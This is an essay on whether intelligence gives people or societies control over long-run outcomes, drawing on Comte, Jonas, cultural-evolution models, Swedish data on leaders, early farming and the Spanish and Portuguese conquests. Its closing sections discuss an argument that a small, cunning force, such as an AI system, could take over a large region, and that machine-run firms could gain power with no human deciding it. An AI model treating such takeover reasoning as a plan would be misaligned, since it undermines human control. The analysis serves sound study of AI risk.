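# Does intelligence give civilisations control over their future? The historical evidence

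## The claim that intelligence brings control, and how to test it

Philosophers of history have argued since at least the early nineteenth century about whether the people or societies that solve problems best also decide how things turn out. Sociologists and historians of technology have since joined the argument. Some think that they do, and point to farming, vaccines and flight, which people deliberately pursued and achieved. Others point to the harm that able people have caused unintentionally, and to plans for whole societies that had results their planners had not chosen. The argument has picked up again in the 2020s among people who study artificial intelligence and want to know what a problem-solver better than any human could bring about, though most of the evidence is about humans.

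### The claim at full strength

Auguste Comte (1798–1857), the French philosopher who coined the word "positivism", put the claim in a slogan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Auguste Comte* translates as "From science comes prevision [foresight], from prevision comes action". Someone who knows a scientific law can predict what will follow from given conditions, and can then arrange the conditions to get the result they want. Comte accepted that nature limits what human action can do, but he also held that the more complex a phenomenon is, the more people can modify it. He ranked society as the most complex phenomenon of all, above living things and far above the planets. By that reasoning, people who understand society should be able to change it more than anything else.

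The argument has a gap, because the complexity that makes a thing easy to change may also make it hard to predict. Many interacting parts offer many places to intervene and many ways for the effects to spread. Comte still needed social science to forecast well. As secretary to Henri de Saint-Simon, he took from him the idea that trade was replacing war as societies industrialised, and concluded that the era of wars was over. One bad forecast doesn't refute a maxim, but this maxim has to cover questions such as where industrial societies were heading.

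A much older argument starts from human dominance over other animals. Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in which man nets the birds and the fish, harnesses the horse and the bull, and "faces no future helpless", except for death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the modern version in *The Power of Intelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Five million years ago, predators had teeth and claws, prey had shells, horns and venom, and no species was winning. The ancestors of humans had little besides soft fingers. Their descendants have built nuclear weapons, manipulated DNA and walked on the Moon, though evolution had no time to adapt their bodies to any of this. Yudkowsky attributes these achievements to a brain that could "find a road to the seemingly impossible".

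People object that success also takes charisma, money or a gun. Yudkowsky answers that charisma comes from the brain too, and that human intelligence produced both guns and money. This answer works well for the species but less well for an individual, who can use guns and money without being clever enough to have invented them.

Comte's maxim and the comparison with animals together give an argument with four links:

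1. **Ability finds means.** People who reason and learn well find ways of doing things that others can't do.
2. **Means add up to power.** Tools, weapons and methods accumulate until those who have them can change a great deal.
3. **Power lets its holder choose outcomes.** Whoever can change a great deal can change it in the direction they want.
4. **Chosen outcomes last.** Rivals, successors and side effects do not undo what the holder brought about.

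The conclusion requires all four steps to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41% ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). An argument can therefore be more likely to fail than to hold even when every step is plausible.

Human dominance over other animals is strong evidence that ability helps people find means and that those means together give them power. It is much weaker evidence that people choose outcomes and make them last. People aimed to land on the Moon, but nobody aimed for the general position of humans on Earth, which resulted from a great many people looking for food, safety and advantage. Yudkowsky's examples of what the human brain has done (smallpox, aeroplanes, wheat, fire) are also jobs where the people doing them could see whether they had succeeded. Nobody alive at the start of a two-century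 period can see how their society turns out by the end.

### The rival thesis

A rival view accepts that ability brings power but denies that power brings choice, because ability enlarges the effects of people's actions faster than it enlarges their foresight. Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued for this view by contrasting ancient and modern technology. In his account, the ploughs and nets described by the chorus in *Antigone* left nature as a whole undisturbed. The effects of an action extended about as far as the person could foresee, nobody was held responsible for the remote results of a well-meant act, and ignorance of those results did little harm.

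Modern technology extended the reach of human action, whose effects now spread widely, last long and often cannot be reversed. These effects also accumulate, so each new step starts from a situation that earlier actors did not face, and past experience is no longer a guide. In Jonas's phrase, "predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge". He also saw a loop in which people must keep inventing to manage their artificial environment, and each success adds to what they have to manage.

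To put this in symbols, which Jonas did not do, let $R$ be how many years ahead the effects of an action reach, and $F$ how many years ahead the actor can usefully foresee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $F$ doubles from 5 to 10 while $R$ goes from 10 to 100. The actor now foresees further, but the stretch of unforeseen effects, $R - F$, has grown from 5 years to 90. So better forecasting by itself does not answer Jonas, because the gap widens whenever $R$ grows faster than $F$.

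Jonas argued from the character of technology and did not count cases, and he overstated the point about experience. By his own account, the shock of damage already done led people to found the science of ecology, so they did learn from experience, though late. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether people usually find out in time to change course.

### Intelligence, power, control

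The dispute can't be settled, or even started, while the main words run into each other.

*Intelligence* is the ability to find ways to achieve goals by reasoning and learning. *Power* is the capacity to cause large changes, whether or not they are intended, so an army that burns down a city by accident has still shown power.

*Control* requires more. A person or a society controls an outcome when the outcome matches their aim, would have been different had the aim been different, and returns to the aim after a disturbance. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room in this sense. When it is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 20 degrees, would be at 18 had someone set it to 18, and returns to 20 after someone opens a window. A broken heater in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees meets only the first condition. The *trajectory* of a society is the course of its population, institutions,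 technology and values over generations. Control over a trajectory can be partial. For example, a government might control the school system but not the birth rate.

Separating intelligence from power conflicts with how the word "intelligence" is often used. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered dozens of definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. AI researchers quote Legg and Hutter's own definition most: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats it as one of the main candidates.

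The trouble with it came out in a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described in May 2026. Someone asked him what intelligence was, and he gave more or less that definition. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, concedes the point: he had defined intelligence as power, and on that definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived". (Patel himself puts power down mostly to authority and to what groups do together.)

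If intelligence simply means getting what one wants, then "intelligence brings control" comes close to meaning "those who get what they want get what they want", and no failure could count against it. If a brilliant planner's plan collapsed, a defender of the claim could reply that the planner wasn't so brilliant after all.

Legg and Hutter's definition can be defended here, because it requires success in a *wide range* of environments and Stalin worked in only one, with a party and a police force at his disposal. His score across a thousand others, in most of which he would start with nothing, might be ordinary. This defence seems right, but it means historians can't measure a person's intelligence by the definition, since they can observe each person in only one environment.

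A more useful reply splits intelligence into two kinds of work. A web supplement to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, separates *prediction*, working out what will happen, from *steering*, getting the world to some destination. Anyone can grade prediction without knowing what the forecaster wants. The grading takes some care. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky is 80% likely to be blue, and earns whatever number she put on the answer that turns out true. Reporting 100% earns her 0.8 on average. Reporting an honest 80% for blue and 20% for not-blue earns $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ (the supplement gives 0.64, having left out the second term). So exaggeration pays. If she earns the *logarithm* of that number instead, her average is

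$$p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

where $p$ is her real belief and $q$ her report, and this is highest when $q = p$. Now honesty pays. Since there is only one world to check against, good forecasters who start from the same information drift towards the same answers.

People can be equally good at steering events and still have different goals, as with two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. The supplement supports this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result in decision theory. Roughly, the theorem states that anyone who pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or acts as though they had a set of probabilities and a "utility function" that ranks outcomes and weighs them against each other. Observation can test how accurate the probabilities are, but it doesn't determine the utility function.

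This only partly resolves the problem of Stalin. It lets us measure one half of intelligence regardless of who is in charge, but an observer still has to judge the other half, steering, by whether people reach their goals, and people with armies reach them more often. Chess avoids this problem because both players start with the same pieces. Outside chess, we have to subtract the advantage that resources give. Another definition in Legg and Hutter's collection does roughly this by counting only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. If we define intelligence as the ability to find means to a goal, and count armies, money and office as power, the four-link argument makes a claim that could turn out false.

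### Unintended and unanticipated

People who write about plans gone wrong usually speak of "unintended consequences". The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in the 1936 article that started the modern study of the subject (and listed five sources of the trouble), wrote of *unanticipated* ones. The Dutch political scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that later writers swapped one word for the other as if they meant the same, and so lost sight of effects that decision-makers foresee, don't want, and put up with. An *unintended* consequence was no part of the actor's aim. An *unanticipated* consequence is one the actor did not expect. Cancer treatment supplies an example of each combination:

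| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | The drug shrinks the tumour, as the doctor expected | A last-resort drug cures a patient whom the doctor did not expect to save |
| **Unintended** | The patient's hair falls out, as the doctor warned | Years later the drug causes leukaemia, at a time when doctors did not know that such drugs could |

The leukaemia now belongs in a different category, because a doctor who prescribes one of these drugs today knows the risk and accepts it. So whether a consequence was unanticipated depends on whose expectations we consider, and when.

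The two kinds of unintended result matter to the disagreement between Comte's heirs and Jonas because they involve different failures. Better foresight might have prevented a harm that nobody expected, but it would not have prevented one that the actor foresaw and either accepted or lacked the power to stop. Jonas's thesis is about foresight, so a long list of "unintended consequences" supports it only to the extent that the people involved were surprised.

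Merton gave two warnings to anyone drawing up such a list. One is that causes are hard to assign. He asked how much of the spread of organised crime in the United States was due to Prohibition. Crime had other causes too, and we can't observe what would have happened without Prohibition. Successes are just as hard to attribute. A government that promises growth and gets it may have caused the growth or merely been in office at the time. It controlled the outcome only if a different aim would have led to a different outcome.

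He also warned that people rewrite their purposes afterwards. His example was a rider who was thrown by his horse and announced that he was simply dismounting. Governments do this too. Historians who take aims from memoirs and victory speeches will greatly overestimate control, because those aims were fitted to the results.

### Five questions for every case

A well-read author can support either side with true stories. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay cites the Moon landings and the eradication of smallpox, while Jonas cites the damage to the biosphere. If fifty of a hundred large projects met their aims, one writer could accurately describe ten successes and another ten failures, and readers of either book would come away with the wrong success rate. The surviving record is also biased in both directions. Spectacular disasters attract more books than working sewers do, but lasting results stay in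 view while many failed schemes leave little trace.

A single case can support either side, depending on the date at which the author stops. Comte wanted to reorganise society on a scientific basis, and his movement looks like a success if the account ends in 1910 but a failure if it ends in 1920. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the movement was active nearly everywhere in the world before the First World War, including in Brazil, Mexico, England, the United States and India. None of that activity survived the war, although Brazil's flag still carries Comte's motto, "Order and Progress".

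Asking the same questions of every case makes it harder to judge cases by different standards, but a handful of chosen cases is still not a fair sample.

1. **What was the stated aim?** The evidence should date from before the result, because of the rider and his horse. Where the people in charge wanted different things, that belongs in the answer.
2. **Was it met?** This includes asking whether the same thing would have happened anyway.
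3. **Who foresaw the side effects?** It might be the people who decided, others whom they ignored, or nobody. A warning that sat unread in an office is a different kind of failure from a harm no one could have guessed.
4. **Could the course be corrected?** Correction takes feedback, meaning information about results that reaches the actor and can change the next action. It also takes an actor who is still able to act, and damage that someone can still undo.
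5. **How long did the result last?** A result that holds for five years while its makers remain in office and one that holds for five generations are both successes, but only the longer-lived one bears on a society's trajectory. The answer should give the date at which the counting stops.

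## How individual ability and shared knowledge become power

The first two steps of the argument, that ability gives people means and that means give them power, hold better for the human species than for any one person. An engineer who designs a bridge uses steel, algebra and the metre, all of which other people invented. So it matters how groups build up such methods, and whether the ablest individuals end up in charge of them.

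### How a group comes to know more than its members

In the 1970s the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson began to model culture mathematically, as something that changes as people pass it on. Joseph Henrich, who studied with Boyd, later explained the theory for general readers in *The Secret of Our Success*. The book is about shared knowledge, meaning the skills, tools and procedures that a group accumulates over generations and that no single member could recreate.

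Accumulation starts with copying, and humans copy very closely. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees skipped them, but the children mostly kept repeating them. The chimpanzees were more efficient in this case, but the children's habit preserves steps that matter for reasons nobody can see, which the chimpanzees would drop.

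Copying alone preserves methods but doesn't improve them. Methods improve when some learners vary them, by accident or on purpose, and others copy whoever gets the best results. Each generation then starts roughly where the best of the last one stopped, and small gains add up.

Group size enters through a model that Henrich published in 2004. Suppose that $N$ learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount $\alpha$, but the attempts scatter, with a spread $\beta$, and a few turn out better than the original. For the particular bell-like curve that Henrich used, the expected change in average skill from one generation to the next is

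$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

The first term is the skill lost in copying. The second is the skill regained because the best of many attempts is well above the typical one. Skill holds steady when the two cancel, at $N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$. If a typical copy falls short by five times the spread, a group needs about 83 learners to keep the skill, and if it falls short by ten times the spread, about 12,400. In this example, a craft that is twice as hard to copy needs a group about 150 times as large. A group that shrinks can therefore lose its hardest crafts even though its members are as clever as before.

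Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Archaeologists find bone tools there in older layers but not in later ones, and he attributed the loss to the island's small population. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd found that, among ten Pacific island societies, the more populous ones had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the population explanation in 2016, arguing that the models produce the effect only under implausible conditions and that it does not appear in much of the archaeological record. Tasmanians may also have dropped some tools because they no longer needed them. It seems safe to say that large groups can hold more knowledge, but it is much less clear how much of any particular gain or loss comes from population size.

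Specialisation further increases the number of skills a group can have. If each member of a band has time to learn a hundred skills, and everyone learns the same ones, the band has a hundred skills. If the members instead divide into fifty trades, each with fifty skills of its own and fifty that everyone learns, the group has 2,550, though no member knows more than before. Members also become dependent on each other, since the potter can no longer make her own knife.

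In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the theory to explain scientific progress. They think the main difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton lived later and had more knowledge to build on. Since the scientific revolution, they add, the distances people can measure in space have grown a trillion-fold, though human brains are still those of hunter-gatherers.

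### A procedure that works without an explanation

Bitter cassava, a South American root crop, shows how far people can get by copying what they don't understand. The raw root releases cyanide. Drawing on fieldwork by the anthropologist Darna Dufour, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon process it. They scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for about two more days before baking them.

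Much of this looks like wasted effort. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and stomach pain, so a cook who stopped there would notice nothing wrong. Chronic poisoning, which causes goitre and nerve damage, takes years to appear and is easy to blame on something else. An intelligent woman who reasoned from her own experience would therefore skip the other steps to save hours of work, and would slowly poison her family without realising it.

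Nobody recorded how the procedure arose. Henrich argues that more thorough families stayed healthier and that their neighbours copied everything successful families did, including pointless habits. Cassava's history in Africa fits this explanation. Portuguese traders took the plant there about four centuries ago without the procedure, and it spread fast because it yields well in poor, dry soil. Some African communities developed good processing methods, but others did not, and badly processed cassava still cripples people today.

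Understanding plays some part. Amazonian growers know that the raw root is poisonous, and the psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that technical reasoning explains much of what Henrich's school attributes to copying. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether improvement requires understanding, using a wheel that rolls down a track at a speed that depends on where four weights sit on its spokes. Students adjusted the weights in turn, and each saw the previous person's last settings. Over chains of five students the wheels got faster, but the students at the end of a chain understood the physics no better than those at the start. So improvement can happen without understanding, at least on a simple device where everyone can see the score.

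Knowing why a method works becomes more useful when conditions change. People who know only that their grandmothers soaked cassava roots for two days cannot tell whether one day would be enough in a drought. The Tukanoans were able to remove the poison for a very long time, but only by their own method. The Australian chemist Howard Bradbury knew what the poison was, so he could look for another. He devised a much shorter treatment for cassava flour, in which people wet the flour, spread it thinly, and wait a few hours while the poison escapes as gas.

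### Do the ablest people end up in charge?

Groups with more knowledge can do more, whoever leads them. People who claim that intelligence brings control usually also mean that, within a group, power goes to those who reason best. Sweden is an unusually good place to test this, because for decades its army examined nearly every young man at about 18, before he had a career. The written test covered reasoning, verbal, spatial and technical ability. The army reported the result on a scale from 1 to 9, with a midpoint of 5 and a standard deviation of about two points. Psychologists also interviewed conscripts and scored them for emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

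*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these records to all of the more than 200,000 people who had stood for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. The scores below are for 2011 and cover only men born between 1951 and 1980. The headcounts and earnings cover everyone in each group, including women.

| Group | People | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
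|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 8,870 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 247 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 320 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 6,825 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6,885 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 1,470 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 5,308 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
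| Academic economists | 248 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 29,514 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Test scores rise with rank in both politics and business. Family background doesn't explain much of this, since politicians' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population. Yet doctors, who mostly have no authority over people outside a clinic, outscored every group of leaders on the cognitive test.

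In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017) used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The 148 who ran the largest firms, with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), averaged 7.16 on the cognitive test, compared with 5.15 for the population and 7.49 for physicians. They stood out more on the psychologists' score, averaging 7.36 compared with 6.37 for physicians. They were also more than four centimetres taller than the average man.

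The median chief executive of a large firm was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% on a weighted combination of cognitive score, psychologists' score and height. About 18,000 men in corporate management scored at least as high on this combination, more than a hundred for every man who ran a large firm. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the pay gap between these chief executives and other men. Adams and colleagues conclude that such traits look necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top, and suggest that experience, connections and luck may account for much of the rest.

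They also asked whether the traits affect how chief executives run their firms. Among roughly 1,700 chief executives who had moved between firms, the traits and the year of enlistment together explained at most about 3% of the differences in how they invested, borrowed and acquired other firms, or in how profitable their firms were. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because abler executives may go to firms that are harder to run. But it gives no sign that men who scored higher at 18 have more control over the firms they later run.

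### What the scores leave open

Barak and Edelman reprint Dal Bó and colleagues' scores and draw a bold conclusion from them. If the skill that such tests measure were the key to leading companies and countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The actual leaders are less than one above it. The jobs that in their view call for longer-range decisions have lower scores than medicine or law, and higher pay. They infer that an artificial system with superhuman reasoning would gain a larger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. (Their other ground, that distant events are too chaotic for extra skill to help much, is a claim about forecasting and needs separate evidence.)

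The top 0.1% test is too strict because reasoning isn't the only thing that matters. When a job requires several qualities that are only weakly correlated, the people who get it are good at all of them and seldom extreme in any. Dal Bó and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the cognitive and leadership scores, so a selector who wants both has to give up some of each.

Averages also hide how strongly the chance of leading depends on the score. Adams and colleagues print the share of each group at every score from 1 to 9, and dividing one share by the other gives the rate at which men at each score ran large firms, relative to the average man:

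| Cognitive score | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rate | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

None of the 148 came from the lowest three scores, which cover a fifth of all men. The rate was still rising at the top score, although that figure rests on only 25 people. Most leaders don't have the top score mainly because few people have it. Part of the rise must come from other advantages that high scorers tend to have. Across companies of all sizes, an extra standard deviation of cognitive score went with a 50% higher chance of being a chief executive, or 28% higher once Adams and colleagues allowed for the psychologists' score and height. The effect is real and moderate in size, and Barak and Edelman's reading understates it.

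The comparison with doctors also has a problem. Swedish medical schools choose applicants largely by school grades and a written admissions test, while mayors don't have to pass an exam. Doctors therefore score high partly because of how they were selected, whatever their work requires. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also questioned how they had sorted the jobs. Scientists can work to very long plans, as the mathematician Richard Hamilton did when he sketched a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman later completed. Many chief executives think about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

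Another objection is that the sample includes only human men, and the test gives the best 4% the same score. Results from within that range can't show what would follow from a difference as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, which is where Yudkowsky's argument starts. But Barak and Edelman think the human advantage over chimpanzees comes more from passing on knowledge than from the gap between individual minds. The research on copying gives that some support, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two causes, because copying a long procedure and noticing a useful variation both take a capable brain.

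The evidence is also limited because mayors and chief executives in a stable democracy hold modest, closely supervised power. It may not apply to dictators such as Stalin, whom no army psychologist tested.

### Authority, groups and tools

Patel had conceded that his definition of intelligence amounted to a definition of power. He then argued that power in the world at large comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel thought games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong picture of power because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning.

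On this account, ability still matters, but mostly at the level of the group. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, the Cornish engineer who built the first high-pressure steam engines, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. Britain, which had a great many people like him, built a global empire. Patel also relies on the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ only modestly predicts a person's income, while a country's average IQ strongly predicts its prosperity. Jones's explanation is that clever neighbours save more, cooperate more and make one another more productive. The national figures are weak evidence, because many of the underlying samples are of poor quality and wealth also raises test scores through schooling and nutrition. Trevithick's story doesn't depend on these figures. He had the ability, but other people ended up with the power, and neither he nor they chose how steam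 would change Britain over the next century.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish capability from power and argue that human power comes from using technology, not from raw intelligence. If they are right, AI is one more technology that adds to what people can do. They class it with electricity and the internet.

In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan asks what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a machine that computes more wins. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet, which researchers have to get from patients and laboratories. For writing, he thinks the limit lies in the task itself. He argues that most tasks are not like chess, but he does not count them, and a few chess-like tasks in important areas, such as breaking into computer systems, could matter more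 than many tasks of the other kind.

Tools and intelligence are also harder to separate than the contrast implies. Shared knowledge gives power only to beings who can learn from it, so a chimpanzee gains nothing from a library, and somebody had to make each improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor can still fairly claim that differences in power *between* human societies have far more to do with tools and organisation than with brains, because the brains have hardly changed.

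Critics of these arguments accept that power belongs to groups but deny that this is reassuring. A person who wants a thousand colleagues has to recruit, train and persuade them, whereas a machine system can be copied in moments, with everything it has learned, and the copies can exchange information faster than people can talk.

Henrich's model helps in assessing the reply, although he built it for human crafts. Perfect copying sets the loss $\alpha$ to zero, so skill never decays and even a tiny group improves. But identical machines in the same situation may all try the same thing, which shrinks the spread $\beta$, and without variation there is nothing better to copy. A million of them could do a million jobs at once and still all overlook the same thing. How far this limits machines depends on how easily they can vary what they try, and arranging that variation is probably easier than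 recruiting a thousand humans.

Copying alone also doesn't bring the authority that Patel describes. People would have to hand it over, or the systems would have to manage without it. Patel expects that firms run by machines would beat other firms in ordinary commercial competition, without any single machine outthinking everybody. In that case, power could change hands without any human deciding that it should.

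### Farming: a change that nobody directed

From about 12,000 years ago, groups in the Near East, China, New Guinea, the Americas and elsewhere took up farming, several of them without knowing of the others. No one planned this shift, which changed the course of human history more than almost anything else.

Cereals show how the change could happen without a plan. Wild wheat drops its grain when ripe, which is how it spreads. Rare mutants keep their grain, so they leave few descendants in the wild. But people who cut ripe stalks carry home more of the mutants' grain, because the other grain has already fallen, and sowing it makes the mutants more common. Archaeologists who study plant remains find that this took a couple of thousand years or more. Over some eighty human generations, people harvesting for that year's food produced a new kind of plant.

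Rough estimates put the world's population at around 5 million when farming began and around 250 million two thousand years ago. This fiftyfold rise took ten thousand years, an average growth rate of about 0.04% a year. At that rate, a village of 100 gains two people in sixty years. Growth came in bursts and was faster in some places, but hardly anyone could have seen the overall trend. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found evidence of the growth in cemeteries, where the share of children and teenagers among the dead goes up after farming arrives. A larger share of young skeletons usually means more births, and settled mothers who could wean babies on porridge probably had children closer together.

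Farming doesn't seem to have made the first farmers' lives easier. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that early cereal growers got no more food for an hour's work than foragers did. But farming produced more food from each field, so the same land could feed more people. Suppose that a valley can feed 30 foragers or 300 farmers. At first, any family that takes up farming can go back to foraging. After the population has grown to 300 over some generations, the valley's people can't go back unless 270 of them leave or starve. Stored grain also fed people who grew none, such as smiths, scribes and soldiers, and eventually the crews that carried the conquistadors.

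It is harder to tell whether farming made people less healthy. A 1984 collection of studies, edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, reported more signs of illness in the skeletons of farmers than in those of earlier foragers in most of the regions it covered. Many studies also found that farmers were shorter, and poor food or repeated illness in childhood stunts growth. But height also depends on genes, and Europe's first farmers were largely migrants from Anatolia, with different ancestry from the foragers they displaced.

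In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by studying the remains of 167 people who had lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They estimated each person's height from the long bones and compared it with the height predicted from that person's DNA. Relative to the heights their DNA predicted, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers. This shortfall then narrowed through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

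When Marciniak and colleagues allowed for differences in ancestry more fully, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. An earlier study by Samantha Cox and colleagues (2019), with more than a thousand skeletons and DNA from about as many people, had found no change in height between the last foragers and the first farmers, either in the bones or in the genetic predictions. Cox and colleagues compared averages for separate sets of people. Marciniak and colleagues had both measurements for each person, which is a better design, but their sample was much smaller. Both studies used genetic scores derived from living people, which predict height less well for people who lived thousands of years ago.

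Every study of this kind relies on graves, which hold a sample of the dead and not of the living, a problem James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992. Someone who dies quickly of an infection leaves bones without lesions, while someone who survives it for years may leave bones with them. More lesions in a farming village could therefore mean that more people were surviving infections. Height has a similar problem, because a population that keeps its sickly children alive will have more short adults.

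So health probably fell in some places, but a general decline is unproven. The case against control doesn't depend on it. The growth in population is not in serious doubt, and as far as anyone can tell, no harvester intended it. Nobody recorded their aims, so we can only guess at the answer to the first of the five questions. Different aims would not have changed much across a whole region anyway. People who preferred foraging could continue for a while, but in most of Europe farmers outnumbered them and took over the land, and DNA from later skeletons comes largely from the incoming farmers.

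People did sometimes turn away from growing crops. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that cereal growing in Britain dwindled some centuries after it arrived, and that people there lived mainly on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts until the Bronze Age. They argued that the population had also fallen, which left enough land to live this way.

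## Conquests by small groups and what the conquerors failed to control

Farming spread over thousands of years with nobody in charge. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century are a better test of whether people with power can choose what happens, because each took a few years and its leaders had definite aims.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses these conquests to dispute the idea that an AI system could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even when it starts with little knowledge of the place and its members are fighting each other. In his view, such a force needs only a modest advantage over its opponents in technology and cunning.

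### Three campaigns

Hernán Cortés had permission to explore the Mexican mainland and bring captives back to Cuba as labourers. McCaa (1995) points out in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* that Cortés had no permission to conquer anything. Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. On the way inland he fought and then allied with the Tlaxcalans, who were enemies of the Aztecs (or Mexica, as the people of the Aztec capital called themselves). In November he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage.

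The next spring the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the men he had left in the capital massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. On 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. They sheltered in Tlaxcala, won over more cities and built thirteen boats for the lake around Tenochtitlan. In May 1521 they came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, and the city fell in August.

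Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons had fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca allies. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

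In 1506, eight years after Portuguese ships first reached India, Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king plan to seize strategic harbours around the Indian Ocean and shut other traders out. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. In 1510 he took Goa, on India's west coast, with help from a local privateer, lost it within months and recaptured it. He took Malacca, on the strait leading to China, in 1511, and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515.

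### Why so few could win

Guns helped the Spaniards less than is commonly believed. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) reprints a passage from *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* in which the historian Matthew Restall says that the Spaniards had few guns and that their powder easily got damp. A soldier was lucky to fire once before he had to use his gun as a club. Restall gives much more credit to the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than Mexican weapons edged with volcanic glass. He attributes the conquests to steel, disease and divisions among indigenous peoples, and thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing.

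Kokotajlo agrees that weapons mattered but doubts that they were enough. Suppose Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it, and left. They would have known the country far better than he did, yet Kokotajlo doubts they would have taken over Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the conquistadors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, such as knowing which promises they could safely break.

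Kokotajlo attributes this skill to experience, because so much inborn talent is unlikely to have turned up in one corner of Europe at one time. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for about a century. Pizarro could copy Cortés's kidnapping of Moctezuma, a ruler Atahualpa had apparently never heard of. If Kokotajlo is right, the conquistadors had an advantage in shared knowledge, and we need not assume that they reasoned better than the people they defeated.

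The military historian Bret Devereaux, whom a reader quoted in reply to Kokotajlo, thinks the gap in military technology was much wider. In his view, steel, horses and disciplined formations would each have given an army from Europe or Asia an advantage in the Americas, probably an overwhelming one. All three were ancient, so a Roman legion would have had much the same advantage if it could have crossed the Atlantic. A wider gap means that less of the conquerors' success was due to cunning, at least in Mexico and Peru.

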